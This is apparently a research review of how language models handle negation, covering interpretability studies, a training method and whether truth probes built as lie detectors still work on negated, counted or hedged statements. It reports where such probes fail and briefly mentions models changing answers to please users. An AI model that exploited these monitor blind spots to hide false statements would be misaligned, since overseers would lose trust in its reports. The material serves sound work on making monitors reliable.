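Factual recall often works by addition. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each add to the score of "Italy". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Process Negation* that "not" doesn't fit this pattern, because it can apply to any concept and doesn't favour any particular answer by itself.

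For a model to complete negated prompts correctly, the effect of "not" has to depend on the word it negates. Suppose instead that every word in the prompt adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible answer. In the prompt "An animal that is an amphibian is a", let *a* be the amount "amphibian" adds to the score of "frog" minus the amount it adds to the score of "dog". Let *m* be the same difference for "mammal" in the matching prompt about mammals. To get both prompts right, the model needs *a* to be larger than *m*. Inserting "not" adds the same number *n* to both differences, so *a* + *n* is still larger than *m* + *n*. But the negated prompts need the opposite order, because "dog" is right for "not an amphibian" and "frog" is right for "not a mammal", so no value of *n* works for both.

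Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could compute negation when asked for an animal that is not an amphibian. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes animals in general and then suppresses amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which promotes suitable answers such as mammals. Earlier interpretability work found attention heads that suppress the words they attend to, which favours suppression, while some neuroscience research favours construction.

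### From "not" to an answer

To compare the two hypotheses, the team wrote 162 questions in four templates each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might begin "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the other replaces "indeed" with "not". They tested six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. Base models have learned to predict text but have no further training as assistants.

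The table gives two scores for the models, both as percentages. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right answer gets a higher logit than the wrong one, for example "dog" over "frog" after "not an amphibian". Sensitivity is the share of affirmative and negated prompt pairs in which "not" shifts the logits toward the negated prompt's right answer, even if the wrong answer stays ahead. If "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points in the affirmative prompt and by 1 point in the negated one, the model gets the negated prompt wrong, but the pair still counts toward sensitivity.

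| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy without late attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The models respond to "not" almost every time, though often too weakly to change the answer. If they were guessing, sensitivity would be around 50%, as negative accuracy is. The choice of "dog" and "frog" as the two answers matters little. Averaging over several right and wrong answers for each prompt raised negative accuracy to between 53% and 64%, still far below affirmative accuracy.

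The last column shows the results after the team disabled attention in the later layers. Each head could attend only to the current token and the first token of the prompt, which carries no meaningful information, so it could not draw on the words between. This raised negative accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points and left affirmative accuracy close to its usual level. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some of these heads are "shortcut heads", which promote words associated with the negated concept and produce sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The gains are somewhat overstated because the team used the same prompts to choose the best starting layer for each model. About a third of the answers were still wrong.

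They also traced how Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, gets from "not" to an answer. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the activation at "amphibian" whether "not" came before it, so early attention had already moved that information to "amphibian". This step may differ in other languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of negation in several languages, notes that in Chinese text a single token can contain both the negator and the word it negates.

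Around layer 14, attention carries information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt. Disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17, where the team locates the shortcut heads, improved accuracy. The logit lens showed that the attention outputs around layer 14 promoted "solid" when the prompt ruled out gases, "America" when it ruled out places in Asia, and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 then raise the scores of specific answers. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one sparse feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

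The evidence that construction matters more than suppression is weaker than the evidence that both occur. A language model checked the ten words that each layer's attention output promoted most, and found at least one related to "not Y" for more than 80% of the prompts. Among the words that attention suppressed most, it found words related to "Y" for more than 30%. But the checker looked at nine layers, so it had up to 90 chances per prompt to find a match. Running it on the affirmative prompts too would show how many matches are coincidental. The most suppressed words are also often meaningless fragments, so counting recognisable words could miss a lot of suppression. The sparse features add only a little support, since the team examined about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features for 8.

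### Models that repeat the excluded answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested negation on a larger scale and in models that people use as assistants. They took questions from six existing datasets about facts, logical puzzles and images, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to make 105,048 pairs of questions. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one.

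The eight models repeated their original answers in 37% (Gemma 3 27B) to 71% (Llama 3.1 8B) of these cases. Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 40% and 52% of cases, respectively. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

Increasing a model's size seems to help with negation more than it used to. According to Hasan and colleagues, Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were often no better at negation than smaller ones, or were even worse, unless they had been instruction-tuned. But in the Gemma 3 family, the repetition rate fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion.

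Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied between models. They also repeated it more often when it was the answer they usually gave to negated questions of that type. For example, a model might tend to say "Paris" whenever a question asks what is not the capital of some country, which is correct for Spain but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues call this tendency "negation bias" and found it in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset that they could compare.

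### Whether these questions are a fair test

Almost any word except "Madrid" correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?", which makes it a strange question to ask. A reader may also suspect a typo and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. Ettinger similarly described contexts such as "A robin is not a" as "highly unconstraining", and therefore only compared two given words instead of scoring BERT's own first choice.

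Yoon and colleagues used a language model to check their questions, and it removed about 17% of the candidates for being ungrammatical, ambiguous or different in meaning from a simple negation. Three of the researchers also reviewed a sample of 240. But the model had been told not to reject a question for being unusual in ordinary conversation. The checks therefore show that the questions are clear when read literally, but they don't show that most people would read them that way. Asking people the same questions would give a useful baseline, as would telling the models that the "not" is intentional.

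The typing-mistake explanation could also account for the link with confidence, since a model that treats "not" as a mistake would be most likely to ignore it when its confidence in the answer is high. The explanation accounts less easily for negation bias, because if a model just ignored "not", the answer it favours on other negated questions should not matter much.

Models handle negation better in more natural sentences, at least in older results. Ettinger gave BERT a few sentences that people might really say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very" followed by "easy" or "difficult". The larger version of BERT preferred the true word in all of the natural negative sentences and in none of the less natural ones. The natural set had only 16 items, and Ettinger suspects that these statements were more common in the training text. Ettinger also describes an experiment on people,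 in which the brain's response about 400 milliseconds after a word suggested that they still expected "bird" after the odd negation "A robin is not a".

Models also fail at negation outside trivia. Hasan and colleagues cite an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. The meaning of "not" can also be unclear in serious settings. *Not What You Meant* (2026) notes that when people reason from missing information, one description can support different conclusions depending on what "not" means. The rates of 37% to 71% probably overstate how often models misunderstand "not", but they also reflect a real weakness.

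### A shared signal and a favourite alternative

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the mechanism, mainly in Gemma 3 12B and in cases where the model had successfully given an alternative answer. They patched the information that attention moves between groups of tokens and measured how far this pushed the model back towards its preference on the original question. A score of 0% means the preference stayed as it was on the negated question, and 100% means it returned fully to what it was on the original question.

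Patching the route from "not" to words such as "the capital of" had its largest effect, 15%, in layers 8 to 11. Patching the route from those words to the end of the prompt had its largest effect, 22%, in layers 22 to 25. Patching the direct route from "not" to the end of the prompt had an effect of only 1%. These results fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that information about "not" first moves to the phrase it applies to.

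Adding "not" changed the activations at the end of the prompt in much the same way whatever the question was about. In layer 22, the change for each question had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the mean change across questions, which Yoon and colleagues call the "negation signal". When they subtracted this signal from the activations in the middle layers, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in up to 49% of cases.

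The signal had much less effect in two of the other models. In Qwen3.5-9B, subtracting it at the chosen layer raised the share of original answers from 1% to 12%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 20% with or without the subtraction, although the signal had some effect at an earlier layer. A single shared direction therefore describes the two Gemma models reasonably well, but it may not be how language models in general represent "not".

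In later layers of Gemma 3 12B, negation changes how the model retrieves an answer. Some attention heads normally attend to "Spain" and promote "Madrid", but they attend to "Spain" less when the question contains "not". Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and promote city names in general. A group of MLP neurons then promotes a particular city, such as Paris. Resetting the five most affected heads to their values from the question without "not" moved the model 21% of the way back to its original preference. Resetting 256 neurons moved it 25%, and resetting both moved it 35%, compared with 2% for random components.

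The neurons suppress more than their description suggests. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that negation causes in them, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the alternative fell by 1.1. The alternative ended up more likely than the original because its log-probability fell much less.

When a question excludes an answer, the model seems to fall back on a usual alternative rather than work out what to avoid. Yoon and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the part of the activation that determines which answer the model prefers within a category. Negation moved this part in a similar direction for all questions in the category, even when the original answers differed, and that direction favoured the model's usual alternative. This explains why the model fails when the question excludes that alternative.

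### Training the model to make larger corrections

The same changes occurred when the model failed, but they were smaller. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Yoon and colleagues strengthened the changes in 606 cases where the model had repeated its answer. Removing what five heads took from "Spain" changed only 5% of these answers, while doubling the changes in the neurons changed 41%.

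The measurements do not support the explanation that a confident model retrieves "Madrid" strongly enough to overwhelm the correction. In all four models, the selected heads' support for the original answer before negation was no stronger in failures than in successes, and in the smallest model it was weaker. The link between confidence and repetition therefore remains unexplained, though it inspired the training method that follows.

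The method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training or ALiT, exaggerates the change that "not" already causes. For the first token of the answer, the training target is

target(β) = logits(original) + β [logits(negated) − logits(original)],

where β is at least 1. Let *g* be the gap between the two highest logits for the original question. The method picks the smallest β at which some other token beats the original answer by *g*. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 12 and "Paris" has 7 for the original question, so *g* is 5. For the negated question, they have 10 and 9, so "Madrid" still wins. With β = 2.5, the target becomes 7 for "Madrid" and 12 for "Paris". A more confident original answer has a larger gap, and the method therefore asks for a larger reversal. A second part of the objective penalises changes to the model's answers on questions without negation.

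Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the six datasets and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model a specific alternative, and direct preference optimization teaches it to prefer that alternative to the original. The table shows the results on the other five datasets as percentages. Diversity is one minus the share of the most common answer, averaged over groups of similar questions.

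| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right type | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

Only ALiT did well on all three measures, and it lowered the average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%. With the other methods, a model can easily learn to avoid repetition in an unhelpful way, by giving either an answer of the wrong type or the same alternative again and again.

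ALiT did not remove negation bias. When the original answer was also the model's usual alternative, ALiT raised the rate of changed answers only from 34% to 40%. When the two differed, the rate rose from 53% to 67%. The reported overall rate of 85% is higher than the rate in either group, so it cannot be their average, and the breakdown must either cover different cases or contain an error. The training also used the same kind of unusual question as the test, so it is unclear whether ALiT would help a model keep the "not" in a summary.

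### Comparing a claim with a negated statement

To keep a "not" in a summary, a model has to detect when a source and a claim disagree, but it doesn't have to name an alternative. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of comparison in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. They gave models one or three assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined.

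They propose that a model makes two comparisons. One is whether an assumption and the claim describe the same event. The other is whether their polarities agree, and this affects the answer only if the events match. Let *pᵢ* be +1 if assumption *i* is affirmative and −1 if it is negated, and let *p_c* be the same for the claim. Let *mᵢ* be 1 if the two have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 if not. Then

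r = Σ mᵢ pᵢ p_c,

and the answer is "true" if *r* is +1, "false" if it is −1 and "unknown" if it is 0. The formula assumes that at most one assumption matches the claim.

If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA", the events match, so *m* is 1. The polarities are −1 and +1, so *r* is −1 and the claim is false. If the claim is also negated, *r* is (−1) × (−1) = +1 and the claim is true. If the claim is "John visited PlaceB", *m* is 0 and the answer is unknown, whatever the polarities are.

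Three of the seven models that Doan and colleagues tested could do the task reliably. The other four were right less than 60% of the time when the events didn't match, and two of them answered "true" to nearly everything. They examined two of the successful models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. With three assumptions, Qwen3-8B was right 99% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89%. Adding or removing "not" in the matching assumption shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant assumption.

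Doan and colleagues tested whether the models compute the formula's variables by using distributed alignment search to swap one variable at a time between prompts. The table shows the percentage of swaps after which the answer matched the formula, for swaps at the last token of the claim and at the token where the model answers. Each figure is the lowest score across several controls, which rule out explanations such as the model copying the other prompt's answer.

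| Swapped variable | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Whether the events match | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |

The separate polarities are easiest to find at the end of the claim and are mostly no longer distinct by the time the model answers, as we would expect if it combines them. The scores of over 99% for agreement are less informative than they look, because when the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the claim is true. The swap may therefore transfer the verdict rather than the agreement, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from their tests.

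Swapping event matching and agreement together gives better evidence that the models use event matching as a gate. The team started with prompts whose answer was "unknown" and tried to change the answer to "true" or "false" by swapping matching, agreement or both. Swapping either one alone succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, while swapping both succeeded in 92% to 98% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 63% to 92% in Phi-4 Mini.

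But the part of the activation that represents agreement doesn't have a fixed meaning. When the team copied it from a prompt without a matching event into one with a match, it reversed the answer almost every time, even when the two prompts had the same value. The answer should have stayed the same in those cases, but did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of them. A model may not compute agreement at all when the events don't match, because agreement isn't needed there.

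The swaps transferred much better to new wording. Those learned from "did not" worked at least 98% of the time with "never", "it is not the case that" and even "failed to", which has no negation word. On 620 examples from MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, swaps at the answer token reversed the preference between "true" and "false" in 85% of cases in Phi-4 Mini and 91% in Qwen3-8B. Making an unmatched pair behave like a matched one was harder, with success rates of about 65%. Real sources rarely repeat a claim's exact subject, verb and object, so matching is likely to be the harder problem in practice. The formula also fails when negation combines with a quantifier. Given the source "No one visited PlaceA", it labels the claim "John visited PlaceA" as "unknown" instead of "false".

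### An ablation that reversed on new sentences

An intervention can have one effect on the sentences used to develop it and another elsewhere. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, studied the smallest version of GPT-2 with 12,000 pairs of simple sentences. They measured how "not" changes the probability of a target word *t*:

NES = log P(t | affirmative sentence) − log P(t | negated sentence).

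Activation patching pointed to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads raised the average score on held-out sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". The score rose for all five forms of negation, including "can't" and "never". On xNot360, a separate set of 360 sentence pairs, disabling the heads lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755.

The result from the simple sentences did not carry over to natural text, where the drop was less than 1%. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads interact differently with natural text, but such a small drop could also mean that the heads hardly matter there.

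It is also questionable whether a positive score is a failure, as Al Mofael and colleagues assume when they count GPT-2 as failing on every sentence about capitals. If the target is "France", a positive score means that the model assigns "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", as a model that handles negation correctly should. If the scores are read this way, disabling the heads made GPT-2 more sensitive to negation in the simple sentences and slightly less sensitive on xNot360.

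### Why the accounts of negation differ

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that models construct the meaning of a negated phrase, while Yoon and colleagues describe a model that weakens one answer and falls back on another. Both groups found some suppression and some promotion, and their prompts probably explain much of the difference in emphasis. "An animal that is not an amphibian" leaves a few familiar groups, such as mammals, which a model can represent directly. "Not the capital of Spain" doesn't correspond to any familiar concept, so it is easier to weaken "Madrid" and choose a popular city. The task that Doan and colleagues used only requires the model to represent whether two statements agree, so it doesn't need an alternative answer.

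The explanations of failure may also overlap, since a head that retrieves "Madrid" from "Spain" would count as a shortcut head if it kept doing so after "not". Removing the contributions of five such heads corrected few errors in Gemma 3 12B, but Zhou and colleagues disabled all the attention heads from a middle or late layer onwards, and used different models. To separate the effects of task and model, researchers could run several of these tasks on one model. Gemma 3 12B would be a good choice because it also did well on the task with assumptions and claims. If subtracting Gemma's negation signal made it treat "John did not visit PlaceA" as "John visited PlaceA", the same signal would be involved in both tasks.

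The difference between the mechanisms matters for overclaiming because a constructed alternative can imply more than the negation. "Not a gas" includes liquids, but the model's attention outputs promoted "solid". A model that treated research findings the same way could turn "the drug did not reduce pain" into "the drug increased pain", a stronger claim than the study supports. Zhou and colleagues prompted for a specific example, so their results don't show whether models also do this when they summarise.

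## Whether truth probes still work on negated and quantified statements

Negation also causes problems for truth probes, which use a model's activations to label statements true or false. These probes rely on a truth direction, which is a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers usually train them on short sentences like "Paris is in France". The resulting probe can be almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind and still label "Paris is not in France" true.

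If a probe fails on "not", we have little reason to trust it on "might" or "some", which change a sentence's meaning in less obvious ways.

### Why a probe can ignore "not"

Suppose the activation at the end of a sentence consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the sentence would be true with any "not" removed, and −2 if it would be false.

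| Sentence | Form | Activation | Score from a probe trained on affirmed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Affirmed, true | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Paris is in Australia. | Affirmed, false | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Negated, true | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Paris is not in France. | Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 6 |

Subtracting false from true gives the truth direction for affirmed sentences,

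t_A = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4),

and the one for negated sentences,

t_N = (1, −2) − (−1, 2) = (2, −4).

The scores in the table are dot products with t_A. If the probe labels sentences with positive scores as true, it gets both affirmed sentences right and both negated ones wrong.

The sum t_A + t_N = (4, 0) is the general truth direction. It depends only on the first number, so it classifies all four sentences correctly. The difference t_A − t_N = (0, 8) is the polarity direction. It depends only on the second number, which shows whether the claim is true once any "not" is removed. Despite its name, it doesn't separate negated sentences from affirmed ones, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both score positively. In a real model, it might reflect something as simple as how often "Paris" and "France" occur together.

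A probe trained only on affirmed sentences cannot distinguish the two numbers, because both indicate truth in its training data. If the first number has size *g* and the second has size *p*, a true negated sentence scores 2*g*² − 2*p*² along t_A. The probe therefore works on negated sentences when *g* is larger than *p*, and gives reversed answers when *p* is larger. Much of the disagreement about truth probes can be understood as a disagreement about which number is larger in which models and layers.

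### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) made the failure on negation widely known in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network, and applied it to LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters. After training on other topics, the probe correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was only 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing.

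They then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probe had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions like those in the example above. They found the same structure in models from the Gemma, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 families. A classifier that used both directions was 94% accurate on simple statements and about as accurate on lies in more realistic situations. In an online discussion of the paper, they acknowledged that the general direction might be a mixture of other features. A mixture that works for "is" and "is not" could fail on another construction. They also listed estimating whether a model treats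 a statement as affirmed, negated or neither as an unsolved problem, which matters for hedges.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (June 2025) that whether truth probes transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the kind of probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmed statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made little difference.

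The trend is clear, but any AUROC above 0.5 counted as transfer, which is a low standard. A probe with an AUROC of 0 separates true from false statements perfectly but with the labels swapped, so an AUROC below 0.5 doesn't show that a model fails to represent whether a negated statement is true.

Other studies examine whether a probe fails because the model lacks a usable representation of truth or because of the probe itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on altered statements instead of reusing old ones. Probes trained and tested on negated statements still worked well, so the model's representations still contained information about whether those statements were true. Performance fell when the researchers added typos or put the words in an unusual order.

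Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026). Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to please a user (AUROC of about 0.55). But a single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on every one, so the narrower probes had missed a general direction. This direction passes the decoding test of robust encoding but does poorly on the intervention test, so it may not affect the model's answers much. Steering along it slightly worsened performance, while steering along directions specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers.

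### From polarity to truth, layer by layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate linear probe at every layer, whereas the researchers above chose which layers to examine. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and they read the activations at the full stop that ends each sentence.

From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new sentences of the same type. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe began to work on both types of sentence.

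The two directions changed in importance over the same layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth.

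Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. If *g* and *p* are about equal there, small differences between topics could decide whether a probe transfers, which may be why their probe succeeded on four topics and failed on two. The timing also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that, in the base model, attention around layer 14 carries the meaning of a negated phrase to the end of the prompt. In earlier layers, the final token may mostly contain information about whether "Paris" and "France" go together.

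The choice of layer can't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. A newer model would probably represent general truth by those layers, but their probes still failed. This supports the view that some models never represent truth consistently across negation, although Levinstein and Herrmann also used a different kind of probe.

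Smaller models can show the reversal much later than layer 10 of 32. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, examined Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 of 28. A direction from affirmed statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmed statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. In the two-number example, this cosine is

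(*g*² − *p*²) / (*g*² + *p*²),

so a value of −0.415 would make *p* about 1.6 times as large as *g*.

Vicidomini chose layer 14 using only affirmed statements. Picking the layer where a probe works best on affirmed statements could therefore mean picking one where it reverses on negated statements.

### Effects of instructions and surrounding text

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether it matters how the prompt presents a statement. In one version, the model read only "The city of Paris is in France." In another, the statement came between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions from the two versions were almost perpendicular. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the version with the question, and on sentences that involve counting, they lost accuracy at most layers.

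The instructions also improved transfer between topics. Probes trained on arithmetic statements such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the statements appeared alone, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with instructions. Directions from differently worded instructions were also very similar.

When Poulis and colleagues kept the question "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer:", the direction was very close to the one from bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright", the direction still changed, though less than with the original question. This is possibly because, after "Answer:", the probe partly detects the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to write. Comparing the probes with the models' answers would help test this, but the researchers didn't examine those answers.

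Text before a statement can also affect a probe's output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed affirmed or negated premises before a statement. The probes' outputs generally changed with the premises, but often also with irrelevant context. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements did very poorly on longer conversations if the lie came before the end. Adding a closing sentence that asked the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation improved their performance considerably.

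The most important hedge in a summary is often in the middle, so reading the activations only at the end could miss it. Reading them after each sentence might work better, but earlier sentences could still influence each reading.

### Statements that require counting

Poulis and colleagues came closest to testing quantifiers with statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. One of the easier statements was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A harder one was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The hardest statements gave counts for two countries and listed six cities.

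Probes trained and tested on two-city statements were almost perfect. For probes trained and tested on five-city statements, the AUROC fell to about 0.82, and the truth direction appeared only in late layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city statements had an AUROC of just 0.57 on five-city ones, barely better than chance. Probes on the other three models, from the Llama and Gemma families, also transferred poorly to the harder statements.

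Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can check a two-city statement by testing each city separately, much as it would check two facts joined by "and", but has to keep a count when there are three.

The fall to 0.82 may partly reflect mistakes by the model. The probes had to predict whether each statement was actually true, so a model that miscounts the German cities would lower the score even if its activations perfectly encoded its conclusion. Prompting the model to judge each statement would help distinguish its errors from the probe's. Longer lists also make longer sentences, which may be harder to probe for other reasons. Neither problem fully explains the poor transfer, because a probe trained directly on the five-city statements did much better than 0.57.

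"Exactly two" is also an unusually precise quantifier. There appear to be no published tests of truth probes on "all", "some", "most" or "no". The closest evidence is on "and" and "or", which mean roughly the same as "all" and "some" when a list is short. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements transferred to both in Llama-3.1-8B, but better to "and" than to "or" on three of the six topics. "Some" could therefore be harder for probes than "all", though models may process these words quite differently from a list of facts.

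### How much a single axis leaves out

A detector based on one fixed direction would need little compute, but it might miss information that a trained probe can use. In July 2026, Vicidomini compared the two on 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted one statement's activation from the other's, then found the direction along which these differences were largest. The table shows how well this direction and a full linear probe separated true from false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

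| Statements | AUROC of the single axis | AUROC of the full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

CounterFact contains many obscure facts, and the model completed only 32% of a sample correctly. TruthfulQA contains common misconceptions. Mixing the two datasets widened the gap from 0.062 to 0.203, which suggests that an axis fitted to several kinds of claim works poorly for some of them. On CounterFact alone, the gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.150 across the 14 models.

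Vicidomini interprets the gap as a sign that truth occupies more dimensions when a model knows less. The comparison doesn't show this, because a linear probe also scores every activation along a single direction. The gap shows only that the direction with the largest differences isn't the one that best separates true from false. Vicidomini also reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as knowledge increases, but in both the Gemma and the Granite families, the model that knew more facts had the larger gap.

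When the pairs included both affirmed and negated statements, the direction with the largest differences was almost the same as the polarity direction (cosine 0.959) and had little in common with the general truth direction (0.157). A detector built by finding the most prominent difference in ordinary text could therefore detect polarity instead of truth.

The results also depended on which token the activations were read from. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop so that both sentences in a pair had the same last token. Without the full stop, the activations also reflected the difference between the words "star" and "planet", and the average gap between axis and probe across six models shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. Comparisons of hedged and unhedged sentences need the same precaution, because "It is possible" and "It is certain" end in different words.

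### What a detector for hedged text would need to pass

There also appear to be no published tests of truth probes on sentences with "may", "might" or "probably". One difficulty is labeling them. Adding "not" to a true statement makes it false, but there is no such rule for adding "might". If a die under a cup has landed on four, "It is a six" is false, but "It might be a six" is true for someone who hasn't looked.

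A probe could respond to the whole sentence or only to the claim inside the hedge. A story could test which it does by saying that a stamp is in the second of three cases and that Nina has ruled out only the first.

| Sentence | Is the claim true without the modal? | Is the whole sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| From what Nina knows, the stamp might be in case 2. | Yes | Yes |
| From what Nina knows, the stamp might be in case 3. | No | Yes |
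| From what Nina knows, the stamp must be in case 2. | Yes | No |
| From what Nina knows, the stamp must be in case 3. | No | No |

A probe that ignores modals would get the two middle rows wrong. Researchers would need to run this test at every layer of the model they intend to monitor, because the layers where probes handle negation reliably differ between models, and the reliable layers for modals may not be the same ones.

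Researchers who test truth probes should report results for affirmed and negated sentences separately. If one sentence in ten is negated, a probe that is right about 95% of affirmed sentences and 10% of negated ones is still 86.5% accurate overall. The negated set should include hedges with negative words, such as "cannot be excluded".

Truth probes need to be tested separately on other constructions, especially quantifiers, "or", and sentences that hedge only one of their claims. A single score can't describe both findings in a note such as "volume loss and probably pneumonia", where only the pneumonia is hedged.

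A probe that labels statements only as true or false may also be unsuitable for hedged claims. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites in 16 models, and that the models had a third signal for statements that are neither. If a model represents "the drug might reduce pain" with this third signal, a low truth score would not mean that the model treats the claim as false.

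## What models learn from training text that denies or qualifies a claim

A model can refer to a qualifier in its prompt while it answers. Training text affects later answers only through the changes it made to the model's weights, so a qualifier in that text helps only if the weights have kept it.

The way models learn gives a reason to expect trouble. Training lowers a loss, which is the sum of −log P(token | earlier tokens) over a document. For a document with a warning *w* followed by a false story *s*, the loss is

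L = −log P(w) − log P(s | w).

Training can reduce the second term by making the story more likely only after the warning, or by making it more likely with or without it. If every document about the story carries the warning, both solutions can fit those documents equally well, and they differ only when someone asks about the story without the warning.

### Warnings around a false claim

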